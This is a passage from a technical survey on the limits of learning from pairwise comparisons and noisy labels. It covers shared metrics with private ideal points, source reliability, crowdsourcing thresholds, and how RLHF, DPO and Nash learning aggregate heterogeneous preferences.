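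When many people perceive items in the same way but have different ideals, M cannot be learned from their combined data if each person makes d or fewer comparisons between items in general position. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) prove this in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* by showing that every possible M then fits the data, even with infinitely many people.

Their proof gives the learner more information than it would have in practice. Instead of just choosing an item, each person reports the exact difference between the two squared distances. When one multiplies these out, θᵀMθ cancels, and the difference becomes

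xᵀMx − x′ᵀMx′ + v·(x − x′), where v = −2Mθ

To explain a person's answers with any wrong matrix M′, the learner needs a list v′ of d numbers that satisfies one linear equation for each comparison. With d or fewer comparisons, there are no more equations than unknowns, so a solution exists whenever the differences x − x′ point in independent directions. They do for almost every set of items unless the comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C, and A with C. A solution still exists with a loop, because its last equation follows from the others. Each additional person adds d new unknowns and at most d equations, so no number of people can rule out M′.

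The same counting shows what happens above the threshold. A person who makes n comparisons uses up d of them on the private part and has n − d left over for M. Since M is symmetric, it has d(d + 1)/2 unknown entries, so T people need on average at least

n = d + d(d + 1)/(2T)

comparisons each to determine M and all the ideal points. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, derived this requirement and showed that, for exact answers, a suitable choice of pairs attains it. For d = 10, one person alone would need 65 comparisons, while 100 people would need between 10 and 11 each. They describe the shared metric as coming "for free", because with many people the cost per person is hardly more than that of learning an ideal point with M already known. This agrees with the impossibility theorem. Sharing M reduces the number of comparisons per person from order d² to order d, but no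 number of people can reduce it to d or below.

In these models, the minimum is one more than the number of private unknowns. It is 2 for a private threshold, k + 2 for k private weights and a threshold, and d + 1 for an ideal point. In the Arena example, with k = 10 and d = 4,096, the last two are 12 and 4,097. The ideal-point minimum would be much lower if M had rank k, since only k combinations of features would then affect anyone's choices. Canal and colleagues show that a low-rank M reduces the number of comparisons needed.

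The minimum applies only to people whose answers help determine the shared part. Someone with exactly d comparisons does not help determine M, but once other people's answers have determined it, d comparisons can be enough to find that person's ideal point. The most active 1% of Arena voters cast roughly 55 to 70 votes each, well above 12 but far below 4,097. A learner could estimate the shared part from these voters alone, although these voters may not care about the same features as everyone else.

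### What random questions can add

The theorem of Wang, So and Vinayak places no restrictions on the ideal points, but a wrong M′ often fits the answers only if the ideal points are rather contrived. Take d = 1, so that items are points on a line and M is a single number. Suppose M = 1 and two people both have their ideal point at 0. One compares items at 1 and 3 and reports a difference of 1 − 9 = −8. The other compares items at 5 and 7 and reports 25 − 49 = −24. The wrong value M′ = 2 can fit both answers, but only if the first person's ideal point is at 1 and the second person's is at 3.

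Under M′, people who compared larger items must also have larger ideals. If a computer assigns the comparisons at random, that pattern would be unlikely. A learner may then assume that the ideals are independent of the questions and average the answers over people. For exact answers, the average for a given pair is xᵀMx − x′ᵀMx′ + v̄·(x − x′), where v̄ is the average of v. With a varied enough set of items, these averages determine M, even if each person answers only one question.

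This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes nothing about how ideals relate to questions. The minimum of d + 1 therefore limits only learners who treat each person's ideal as an arbitrary unknown. Averaging is harder with votes, because the share of people who prefer x also depends on the shape of g and how the ideals are spread out.

### Items in low-dimensional groups

Wang, So and Vinayak propose another way around their theorem, which keeps the ideal points arbitrary but restricts the items. Suppose a large group of items lies in only r dimensions, where r is much smaller than d. For two items in the group, the difference x − x′ also lies in those r dimensions, so only the part of v in those dimensions affects the answer. The person answers as if their ideal point lay in those dimensions, even if it is far outside them. The number of private unknowns falls from d to r.

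If the answers are exact, the pairs are suitably chosen and the items are varied enough, r + 1 comparisons from each of r(r + 1)/2 people suffice to determine the part of M that applies within the group. The learner does this for many groups, then solves linear equations for the M that agrees with all the parts. The solution is unique only if the groups together cover enough directions. A group with r = 1, whose items all lie on one line through the origin, supplies one number, so at least d(d + 1)/2 such groups are necessary, or 55 for d = 10.

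The number of groups needed grows quickly with d. For d = 4,096, M has about 8.4 million unknown entries, and a group with r = 10 supplies at most 55 of them, so the learner needs at least about 153,000 groups. If each person makes 11 comparisons within one group, only one of the 11 is left over for estimating M, so the learner needs at least 8.4 million people. Low-dimensional groups therefore reduce the number of comparisons each person must make, but not the number of unknown entries in M.

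For noisy votes, Wang, So and Vinayak adapt a guarantee from Canal and colleagues. If T people make n comparisons each within a group, and the entries of M and the ideal points are bounded, the squared error in that part of M is at most of order

√((r² + rT)/(nT))

As T grows, this upper bound on the error approaches √(r/n) instead of zero. For r = 1 and n = 4, it never falls below 0.5, ignoring constants. The guarantee therefore does not show that many people with four votes each can determine M accurately, even though four is above the minimum of two for exact answers. The actual error may be smaller than the bound, but fitting a private parameter for every person can also cause a lasting bias.

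Their guarantee for the whole of M separates this bias from random error. If there are L groups, the total error is at most of order

(γ√L + ηd√(log d))/σ

where γ limits the bias in each part, η limits its total error, and σ measures how well the groups cover the possible directions. When the groups point in random directions, σ grows roughly as √L. Adding groups then averages out the random error but leaves the bias, which a learner can reduce by collecting more comparisons from each person or by applying a statistical correction.

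Wang, So and Vinayak tested the method on simulated data, with groups of dimension 1 and votes that followed a logistic curve. With d = 10 and 80 groups, two comparisons per person were enough to recover M well, and more comparisons improved the result. In another test, 60 people per group made four comparisons each. The estimates became useful once the number of groups exceeded d(d + 1)/2, the number of unknowns in M. For d = 10 and 80 groups, this design uses 19,200 comparisons to estimate 55 unknowns.

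The method also worked when votes were less noisy than the learner assumed, and when items lay near their groups instead of exactly in them. It became less accurate as items moved further away, until there were no groups left to use. The experiments used only simulated items, people and votes, so they do not show whether real items form such groups. Wang, So and Vinayak leave that question, and a method for finding such groups in real data, to future work.

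## The view that more sources may not help when their reliability is unknown

In the models above, sources differ in their weights, thresholds or ideal points. Suppose instead that all sources have the same right answers and differ only in how informative their labels are. For example, some hospitals diagnose less carefully than others, and some raters click at random instead of reading both answers. This excludes raters who differ in taste, since they have no common right answer. The learner then has no source-specific part to learn, but with only a few labels from each source, it may be unable to tell which sources to trust.

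### One best classifier, sources of unequal value

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, study yes-or-no classification in which the same classifier, h*, is the best available for every source. The goal is low error on one source, the target. The learner has m labels from the target, possibly none, and n from each of T other sources. A classifier's excess error is its error minus that of h*.

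How fast the excess error can fall depends on a noise exponent κ between 0 and 1. Any classifier must disagree with h* on a share of inputs no larger than a constant times its excess error to the power κ. If labels are right at least 60% of the time at every input, excess error grows at least in proportion to the share of disagreements with h*, so κ = 1. At κ = 0 the condition imposes no restriction, and labels may be arbitrarily close to coin flips. With N labels from the target itself, the best guarantee is of order N^(−1/(2−κ)), which is 1/N for κ = 1 and 1/√N for κ = 0.

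A transfer exponent ρ measures how informative a source is about the target. If a classifier has excess error e on the source, its excess error on the target is at most of order e^(1/ρ). Suppose two hospitals, one the source and the other the target, use the same cut-off on a blood test to decide who is ill, but the source hospital sees few borderline patients. A badly placed cut-off causes few errors there, so its data are little help in finding the right one. With ρ = 2, an excess error of 1% at the source could correspond to an excess error of 10% at the target.

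A learner who knows every ρ can pool the labels of the s sources closest to the target and ignore the rest. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and ignoring the target's own labels, the best possible guarantee is the smallest value, over all choices of s, of

(ns)^(−1/((2−κ)ρ̄))

where ρ̄ is the average exponent of the s sources. Take κ = 0, three labels per source, 100 sources with ρ = 1 and a million with ρ = 4. Pooling only the 100 good sources gives 300^(−1/2), or about 0.06. Pooling everything gives about 0.16, although it uses 10,000 times as many labels.

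### Why the data cannot identify the good sources

Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that a learner who does not know how the sources rank cannot, in general, match the rate of one who does. If κ is below 1, the number of labels per source n is less than 2/κ − 1, and the number of sources T is large enough, no method without this knowledge can guarantee an excess error better than order m^(−1/(2−κ)). The learner could get that from the target's own m labels, so the other sources do not improve the guarantee. For the same problems, a learner who knows the ranking can make the excess error arbitrarily small, given enough sources. The condition on n allows any number of labels per source when κ = 0, up to 18 when κ = 0.1, and only one or two when κ = 0.5.

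The proof needs only two inputs. All classifiers agree on the first, so the learner only has to find the correct label for the second. A few good sources always supply the second input with its correct label, while many noisy sources label it correctly only slightly more than half the time. Each good source therefore gives n identical, correct labels, but some noisy sources also give n identical labels by chance, and these are wrong almost as often as they are right.

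In a simplified example, suppose there are 100 good sources and a million noisy ones, each with three yes-or-no labels, and the noisy labels are coin flips. A learner that knew which sources were good would need only one label from them. Without that knowledge, it also has to consider the roughly 250,000 noisy sources whose three labels agree. Among these, the number of unanimous yeses will typically differ from the number of unanimous noes by about 500, in either direction, which is much more than the 100 that the good sources add to the correct side. The learner's best strategy is to choose the more common unanimous answer, which will be right about 58% of the time.

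More labels per source solve this particular problem. With ten labels each, only about 2,000 noisy sources are unanimous by chance, and the learner is correct about 99% of the time.

The theorem also requires a very large T. With the constants in the main step of the proof, hiding 16 good sources at κ = 0 takes about 17 million noisy sources with one label each, or 4.5 × 10¹⁵ with three labels each. These numbers are probably much larger than necessary. In the coin-flip version, about a thousand noisy sources with three labels each are enough to make 16 good ones hard to detect.

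### Conditions under which pooling works

A ranking of the sources by closeness to the target is enough to restore the best rate, even if the learner knows neither κ nor the values of ρ. Hanneke and Kpotufe's method forms one pool from the closest source, another from the closest two, and so on up to all of them. For each pool, it discards the classifiers that do significantly worse than the best one on that pool. It then returns any classifier that was never discarded. With high probability h* is never discarded, so at least one classifier remains, and any that remains must do well on the best pool. The learner doesn't need to know which pool that is.

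The ranking doesn't have to be exact, because the order of two sources hardly matters if both belong in the best pool or both belong outside it. In some applications a rough ranking is already known. When conditions change slowly, for example, recent data are usually more relevant than old data, and the method then works with a single label from each point in time.

Without a ranking, simple pooling is still close to optimal if κ = 1. It also works if a fixed fraction of the labels, such as a third, comes from sources close to the target, because the error then depends on how good that third is and not on the worst sources. For example, pooling votes should work for a crowd in which every third person is careful. The theorem therefore matters mainly when good sources are rare and the others are close to guessing. A question that only one rater in ten thousand can answer is closer to the situation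 in the proof.

### More labels per source

Hanneke and Kpotufe left open whether many labels per source would remove the difficulty when κ is above 0. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, show that they do not. In their construction even the better sources are noisy, so they don't stand out however many labels each supplies, provided that T is at least

n^(nκ/(1−κ))

For κ = 0.5 this is nⁿ, which is 27 sources with three labels each, 10 billion sources with ten labels each, and about 10²⁶ sources with twenty labels each. The problem appears at some T for any n, but at ten labels per source that T already exceeds the number of people on Earth.

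By the theorem, no method using only the data can guarantee an excess error below order (n√T)^(−1/(2−κ)). With κ = 0.5, n = 10 labels per source and T = 10 billion sources, that is about 10⁻⁴. About 4.6 million of the sources in this construction are of the better kind, and a learner who knew which ones could reach 8 × 10⁻⁶ or lower. Not knowing therefore makes the guaranteed error at least 13 times as large. But the limit still falls as T grows, and ten labels from a single source would guarantee only about 0.2. The title is thus stronger than the result, which rules out the best rate but leaves room for large gains from adding sources.

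In that construction, simple pooling reaches the limit up to a logarithmic factor, so no method can do much better without outside information. Hanneke and Xu also give an example where pooling fails badly, in which one source's labels clearly favor the right answer and the labels from all the others are coin flips. If the number of sources is at least of the order of n, the random labels obscure the good source's signal in the pooled data. A better method looks at each source separately, discards the classifiers that do significantly worse than the best one on that source, and returns one that remains after every source has been checked. Its excess error falls as 1/n. This method needs enough labels from the good source to rule out any classifiers, and three labels will rarely be enough.

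Pooling is also nearly optimal when there are few sources with many labels each, roughly when T is no more than a power of log n. It is still unknown what happens between that case and the enormous T of the impossibility theorems, or what the best rate is for a learner without outside information.

### The Dawid–Skene model

When several raters label the same items, their agreement is evidence of their reliability. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard model in 1979 to combine several clinicians' judgments about the same patients. Each item has one true class, and each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of the chances that the rater will assign an item of each true class to each possible class. The model assumes that, given the true class, raters make errors independently and no item is harder than another. With two classes, the simplest version gives rater j a single number pⱼ, the chance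 of being right.

Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and let aⱼ = 2pⱼ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who guesses. The average product of the labels that raters 1 and 2 give to the same items is a₁a₂. With three raters, the learner can therefore calculate

a₁² = (a₁a₂)(a₁a₃)/(a₂a₃)

without knowing any true class. If the three averages are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, then a₁² = 0.64, and rater 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time. Agreement alone cannot determine which, because a crowd that is always wrong agrees just as well as one that is always right. The learner has to assume that raters are right more often than not on average.

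Three raters rarely share enough items for this calculation. Dawid and Skene used expectation maximization (EM), which starts with guesses about the true classes, usually from a majority vote. It then alternates between estimating each rater's error rates from the current guesses and updating those guesses by giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.

### A threshold for learning who is reliable

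Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, worked out how much overlap between raters is enough. Each item gets ℓ labels, and each rater labels n items and never returns. The quality of the crowd is

q = average of (2pⱼ − 1)²

If 30% of raters are always right and the rest guess, q = 0.3, the same as in a crowd where everyone is right 77% of the time.

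Their method assigns items to raters at random and then, like EM, alternates between items and raters. It estimates each item's answer by a weighted vote and raises a rater's weight when the rater's answers match these estimates. In judging a rater on an item, it always leaves out that rater's own answer to the item, so nobody gains weight by agreeing with themselves. The guarantee applies if raters are right more often than not on average, there are enough items, and

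(ℓ − 1)(n − 1)q² > 1

With q = 0.3 and ℓ = 5, the left side is 0.36(n − 1), so each rater must label at least four items. The table gives the fewest labels per item that satisfy the condition.

| Items per rater (n) | Labels per item, q = 0.3 | Labels per item, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | impossible |
| 2 | 13 | 102 |
| 3 | 7 | 52 |
| 4 | 5 | 35 |
| 13 | 2 | 10 |

More labels per item can make up for fewer labels per rater, as long as each rater labels at least two items. If each rater labels only one item, the learner has no other answers from that rater to judge their reliability by, and can only count votes.

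Above the threshold, Karger and colleagues prove that the share of items their method gets wrong is at most

2e^(−ℓq/(4σ²)), where σ² = (3 + 1/(q(n − 1))) × S/(S − 1)

and S is the left side of the condition. This formula shows how the error falls as ℓ grows, but it is far too loose to predict the error with few labels. At ℓ = 5, n = 4 and q = 0.3, the bound is 1.99, which is meaningless for a share. Even with unlimited items per rater, it falls below the 50% error of random guessing only at 56 labels per item. The actual errors may be much smaller.

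Below the threshold, there are only simulations and no such theorem. The error in the simulations grew with each round of the method, so stopping after the first round, which is essentially a majority vote, worked best. EM and other methods behaved similarly.

Weighting raters by their reliability can give much lower error than a majority vote. Suppose again that 30% of raters are always right and the rest guess. Any single label is right 65% of the time, and a majority of five is wrong on 23.5% of items. With the same five labels, a learner who knew which raters were reliable would be wrong only when none of them had labelled the item and its guess was also wrong, which happens 8.4% of the time. As q falls, the number of labels per item needed for a given error grows as 1/q with the method of Karger and colleagues, but as 1/q² with a majority vote in this kind of crowd. If all raters are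 equally reliable, however, weighting them gives no advantage.

Karger and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order 1/q for the worst crowds, even if it chooses each new rater's items based on all earlier answers. This is because a good rater, once found, never comes back. They conclude that a requester needs a lasting record of raters' reliability to benefit from choosing items this way. Such a record plays much the same role as the ranking in Hanneke and Kpotufe's method.

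### One label per item

On Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own prompts, so most items get a single label. With ℓ = 1, the left side of Karger and colleagues' condition is 0, so the condition fails however many votes each person casts. EM doesn't help either, because with one label per item it starts by treating every label as correct and then estimates that every rater is perfect.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) uses the content of the items to estimate raters' reliability even when each item has only one label. The method first trains a neural network on all the raw labels. Because similar images usually belong to the same class, the network can predict what other raters would have said about an image that only one rater has seen. The method estimates each rater's confusion matrix by comparing that rater's labels with the network's predictions,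 then retrains the network, giving less weight to labels that are probably wrong. Two rounds were enough in the experiments.

Most of the tests used simulated raters. One used 50,000 small images in ten classes, with 100 raters who were either always right or guessing. With one label per image, the method did almost as well as a learner that knew the raters' true confusion matrices. When only 20% of raters were reliable and the total number of labels was fixed, labelling each image once gave better results than labelling fewer images several times. But with standard EM, results improved as labels per image rose from one to five. One label per image also gave better results in a larger test with 1.2 million labels from 1,000 simulated raters.

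The evidence from real raters is weaker. The researchers used the original annotations of MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which about nine people per image marked which of 80 kinds of object were present. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which penalizes both missed objects and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. With all nine labels, the score was 0.433 for a majority vote, 0.447 for EM and 0.451 for the new method, compared with 0.512 for training on the final, corrected labels. The new method's advantage over EM was slight, but larger with fewer labels per image. With a fixed total of 35,000 labels, one label per image was again best.

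Khetan and colleagues also prove that labelling each item once is the best use of a fixed budget if raters are right at least 82.5% of the time. But the proof requires a large number of labels per rater, at least

n ≥ 4,096 × ln(64T/δ)

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For 1,000 raters and δ = 0.05, that is about 58,000 labels each. The experiments worked with far fewer, about 1,200 per rater in the larger test and 500 in the smaller one, but an Arena voter gives two or three. The method thus removes the need for several labels per item by relying on many labels per rater.

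Even a few labels give some evidence of whether a rater is reliable. Suppose that 30% of raters are always right, the rest guess between two options, and the network's predictions are correct. If a rater agrees with the network on all three of three labels, the chance that the rater is reliable rises from 30% to 77%. If they agree on all ten of ten, it rises to 99.8%. Real votes are less informative, because even a careful rater will sometimes disagree with the prediction when two answers are about equally good.

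The method also works only if the network does not learn the raters' mistakes. If most raters prefer confident answers to correct ones, the network will probably learn to do the same, and the method will rate the careful raters who disagree as less reliable. Repeated labels would not solve this, since the majority would make the same mistake.

The later paper *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (2019) replaces the alternating rounds with a single optimization. The method starts by treating every rater as perfect, then adjusts the network and all the confusion matrices together. A penalty on each rater's estimated chances of being right discourages it from explaining every label as correct. The paper reports that this simpler algorithm matches or beats Khetan and colleagues' method on three datasets. It must still estimate a whole confusion matrix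 for each rater, which for ten classes means 90 free numbers.

### Sources that may be adversarial

All these models assume that bad sources are merely uninformative. Someone who wants a particular AI model to win, or a company that wants to mislead a competitor, might instead supply false labels deliberately. Konstantinov and colleagues studied this problem in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020). According to Hanneke and Xu's summary, a learner can approach the best possible error as long as fewer than half of the sources are corrupt. But Hanneke and Kpotufe note that the same paper shows the error cannot fall faster than 1/n, however many sources there are.

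A short calculation shows where this limit comes from. Suppose two classifiers disagree on a share D of inputs, and a fraction α of the sources are corrupt. An honest source with n labels reveals which classifier is right only if at least one of its inputs falls where the two disagree, and the chance of that is at most nD. The corrupt sources can make all their inputs fall there and label them according to the wrong classifier. They can therefore cancel the honest evidence completely if

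nD ≤ α/(1 − α)

If 10% of sources are corrupt and each source supplies three labels, a learner could not distinguish two classifiers that disagree on up to 3.7% of inputs, even with a billion sources. It therefore cannot guarantee an error below about 2%. With 100 labels per source, the 3.7% limit falls to about 0.1%.

Uninformative sources do not impose this limit. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that pooling achieves errors well below 1/n if a fixed fraction of the sources is close to the target and the others are only noisy. The noise in different sources averages out, whereas adversaries can all bias the result in the same direction. Adding sources in the same proportions does not help against adversaries, because it adds corrupt sources as fast as honest ones. More labels from each source do help, because each honest source is then more likely to reveal the difference.

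## The view that one judgment per person cannot reveal the average preference

Even careful and honest raters may differ in taste, and the developer of a single model then has to combine their preferences. If the goal is to maximize average utility, one vote per person may not be enough to identify the best option, even with infinitely many voters.

### An example with two options

Suppose that 85% of people mildly prefer B and 15% strongly prefer A. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person's log-odds of choosing A (the natural logarithm of the chance of A divided by the chance of B) equal β(u(A) − u(B)), where utility u runs from 0 to 1. If β = 5 and the log-odds are −0.5 in the larger group and +4 in the smaller one, each person in the larger group gains 0.1 in utility from having B instead of A, and each person in the smaller group gains 0.8 from having A instead of B.

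| People | Log-odds of choosing A | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 85% who mildly prefer B | −0.5 | 37.8% |
| 15% who strongly prefer A | +4 | 98.2% |
| Average of this population | +0.175 | 46.8% |
| A uniform population | −0.127 | 46.8% |

The average log-odds are 0.85 × (−0.5) + 0.15 × 4 = +0.175, so A has the higher average utility, yet it wins only 46.8% of the votes. In the uniform population of the last row, A also wins 46.8%, but B has the higher average utility. If each person votes once, the two populations produce the same distribution of votes. After 10,000 votes the standard error is half a percentage point, so the learner can be confident that B wins more often, but it can't tell which option has the higher average utility, however many people vote.

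The cause is the curve that converts differences in utility into probabilities of voting for A, which flattens at both ends. Average utility averages the differences themselves, while the share of votes averages the probabilities. If the smaller group's log-odds rose from 2 to 4, the population's average log-odds would rise by 0.3, but A's share of the votes would rise by only 1.5 percentage points. Even if that group chose A every time, A would get only 47.1% of the votes. Repeated votes by the same person would reveal how strong that person's preference is, which is why Aiyer and Shao ask for them.

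### How general the impossibility is

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved an early version of this result for two options and two types of people who always choose the option they prefer. Such people's votes show how many prefer each option, but not how strongly. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' votes therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly and harms the students who need the money.

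In the Bradley–Terry model, raters vote more consistently when their preferences are stronger, so their votes contain some information about strength. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that this information is not enough to recover the average utilities. With two raters, two options and unlimited votes that do not identify the rater, every algorithm's estimate can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. Suppose that A wins 40% of the votes. Both raters may have log-odds of −0.41 of choosing A, or one may have +1.38 and the other −6.9, which gives an average of −2.8. Reducing the second rater's log-odds further lowers the average without limit but hardly changes the share of votes A wins.

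In this two-rater case, however, the majority still identifies the better option. If the raters' chances of choosing A sum to more than 1, their log-odds sum to more than 0, because the curve is symmetric. The theorem of Procaccia and colleagues therefore concerns the size of the average utilities rather than their order.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to the ranking of the options. Its Proposition 5.1 shows that, without information about who cast which vote, no method can learn the ranking by average utility for every population. This holds for two or more options, two or more types of people and any continuous curve relating utility to votes. The paper also considers an approximate correction for the curve, but this requires knowing how much utility differences vary from person to person, and no method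 that minimises an average loss over anonymous votes can estimate that variance consistently. One direct score per rater also leaves the variance between raters unidentifiable, but with votes the unknown variance affects the estimate of the mean as well.

Some populations may still be learnable despite the theorem. Procaccia and colleagues note that earlier positive results for mixed populations require enough options, because past a certain number, each extra option adds more win rates than unknown utilities. These results also require a limit on the number of types of people, and some populations remain unidentifiable even with two types and many options.

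### Borda count

Developers usually fit one score to each answer, choosing the scores that make the observed votes most likely under a single Bradley–Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if all pairs appear equally often, these scores rank the answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning against the other answers.

An equation from Procaccia and colleagues explains why. At the best fit, every answer x satisfies

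observed win rate of x = λr(x) + predicted win rate of x

where r(x) is its score and λ is a small penalty that keeps the scores finite. Both terms on the right increase with the score, so an answer that won more often must get a higher one. Nothing in the equation refers to how much any voter cared.

When there are only two answers, the Borda count picks the majority winner. With three or more, the result also depends on which pairs people see. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people. The utilities are measured in log-odds, so β = 1 and utilities can exceed 1.

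| Answer | Utility for type 1 | Utility for type 2 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second answer has the highest average utility and narrowly beats the first, which wins 49.8% of the votes between them. But the first wins 57.5% of votes against the third answer, while the second wins 52.0%, so showing the third answer more often helps the first more than the second. If the third answer is the opponent in 2% of comparisons, the second has the higher Borda count, but at 4% the first overtakes it. The ranking would change in this way even with unlimited votes and no change in anyone's preferences.

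Borda count can also favour an answer that no one likes much. In another of their examples, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and a third slightly prefer a medium length. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other two lengths.

Shirali and colleagues examined how often the choice of pairs could matter for real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They estimated the utility of each answer option for different groups of respondents, then calculated the Borda count for different ways of sampling the options. A change in the sampling altered the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top choice for 136. In half the cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough.

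In one survey question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing from four options that ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". With equal sampling, the Borda count ranked the third option first, although it was only the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and those who leaned to neither party. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. The researchers chose this question as an illustration, and the respondents never compared options in pairs. The 20% therefore depends on the model that converts survey answers into utilities, and on treating everyone in a group as alike.

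Real datasets rarely show all answers equally often. Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more frequently, which Gölz and colleagues consider a possible source of bias. Near-duplicates have a similar effect, because ten versions of one answer give every other answer ten chances to win or lose against it. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble many others, and prove that adding near-duplicates then changes the scores very little. This weighting makes the fit less sensitive to how the data were collected, but does not make it recover average utility.

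### How much utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by a method's distortion. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility any output could achieve by the average utility the method achieves with unlimited votes. The distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, average utility is half of what it could have been.

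With one vote per person and a large number of options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5, this is 2.53. The formula divides the slope of the vote curve at zero by its average slope between utility differences of 0 and 1. A very small difference in utility changes the chance of a vote by 1.25 per unit of utility, while a full unit changes it by only 0.493.

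Their proof builds a population in which this difference hides the best option. Suppose about 2.5% of people get a utility of 1 from one special option and 0 from every other, while the remaining 97.5% get 0 from the special option and 0.01 from every other. With β = 5, these shares make the votes on every pair of options split evenly. The special option has an average utility of 0.025 and the others about 0.010, but the votes are the same as if all the options were equally good. No method can do better than picking at random, which with a thousand options will almost always pick a wrong one.

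In this population people lose only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, so high distortion need not mean a large absolute loss. But the loss can also be large. If 41.6% of people gain 1 from A and the other 58.4% gain 0.35 from B, the votes again split evenly at β = 5, although A's average utility is 0.21 higher.

The bound applies to every method, but some methods do worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits scores to the votes, then trains the model to give high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate scores and adjusts the model's probabilities to best explain the votes. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a model whose answers would win at least half the votes, on average, against any permitted rival's. The model may vary its answers at random.

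In Gölz and colleagues' analysis, RLHF and DPO have the same distortion. When training can change the model freely, both choose the answer with the highest Borda count, and their distortion is at most the square of the general lower bound. For large β, their distortion is at least about β, which is twice the general lower bound. Nash learning's distortion equals that lower bound exactly.

| β | Chance of choosing an option that is better by 1 | Nash learning, and lower limit for any method | Upper limit for RLHF and DPO |
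|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The problem almost disappears when β is small, because the curve is nearly straight over the range of utilities. Average utility is therefore easier to identify when voters are noisier, although the learner needs more votes to average out the noise.

In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the original one, and this can make RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three answers, one of which is very common in the comparisons but very rare in the original model's output. No set of scores can match all three win rates, so the fit is least accurate for the other two answers, which voters seldom compare with each other. The trained model has to choose between those two, because it can hardly use the common answer while staying close to the original.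 The distortion of RLHF then grows exponentially with β, and if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently, no function of β bounds it. The distortion of Nash learning stays within the bound in the table in all these cases. At β = 5, that guarantees at least 39% of the best average utility that a model equally close to the original could achieve.

The Arena's leaderboard uses the same kind of fit as RLHF, without any constraint to stay close to an original model. For large β, a lower-ranked model could therefore have about β times the average utility of the top-ranked one. These are worst cases, and how much utility real systems lose depends on how people's preferences vary.

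### Symmetric disagreement

In the example with two options, a small minority has much stronger preferences than the majority. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that one vote per person is enough to rank the options if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for any two options, people's utility differences are as likely to fall above the average as below it. The standard economic model of varied preferences, in which people's weights follow a normal distribution, satisfies this condition.

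If the average difference in utility between two options is zero, the votes split evenly, by the same symmetry that made single labels useless for learning the shared representation. Raising the average difference raises everyone's chance of choosing the first option, so that option gets more than half the votes exactly when its average utility is higher. This also explains the case of two equally weighted raters, whose utility differences are always equally far above and below their average.

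Even under symmetry, the standard fit can be wrong when it must find one scoring rule for many pairs. Suppose that person t's utility is a weighted sum of known features, with coefficients θₜ. Aouad and colleagues show that, for normally distributed feature differences, the standard fit recovers the direction of a weighted average of the θₜ. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over pairs, where p is that person's chance of choosing the first option, so someone whose choices are nearly certain gets almost no weight. For the pair in the example above, p(1 − p) is 0.235 in the mild group and 0.018 in the strong one, a thirteenfold difference.

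The sign estimator instead uses the scoring rule that agrees with as many votes as possible, regardless of how confident its predictions are. Under symmetry and some conditions on the features, it recovers the direction of the average θ. Its error falls in proportion to N^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many votes. Earlier methods of similar generality have a rate of about N^(−1/d), so halving the error with ten features would take about a thousand times as many. However, the constants in the new bound also depend on d. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard in general, so in practice Aouad and colleagues replace the count of agreements with a smooth approximation.

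They tested the method on 200 "digital twins", which are language models prompted with a real person's answers to a long survey. The twins stated how likely they were to prefer each answer in 43,834 pairs, and the researchers treated the utilities fitted to these probabilities as the truth. With 200,000 simulated votes, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63 to 41 degrees. It ranked about 8% of pairs wrongly, compared with 12% or 13% for standard fitting. The twins' preferences were not symmetric, so the method can help even when its main assumption fails. But the standard fit still ranked almost nine pairs in ten correctly, and simulated people may disagree less than real ones.

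Votes on a single pair can't show whether disagreement is symmetric. The uniform population in the first example is symmetric and the 85/15 population is not, yet both give A 46.8% of the votes. A learner that assumes symmetry will therefore be wrong about the 85/15 population.

### Comparing similar answers

Knowing how utility depends on features can help even without symmetry. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that one comparison per voter is enough to find the option with the highest average utility if each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. This does not contradict the impossibility results, which allow each person's utilities for different options to be unrelated.

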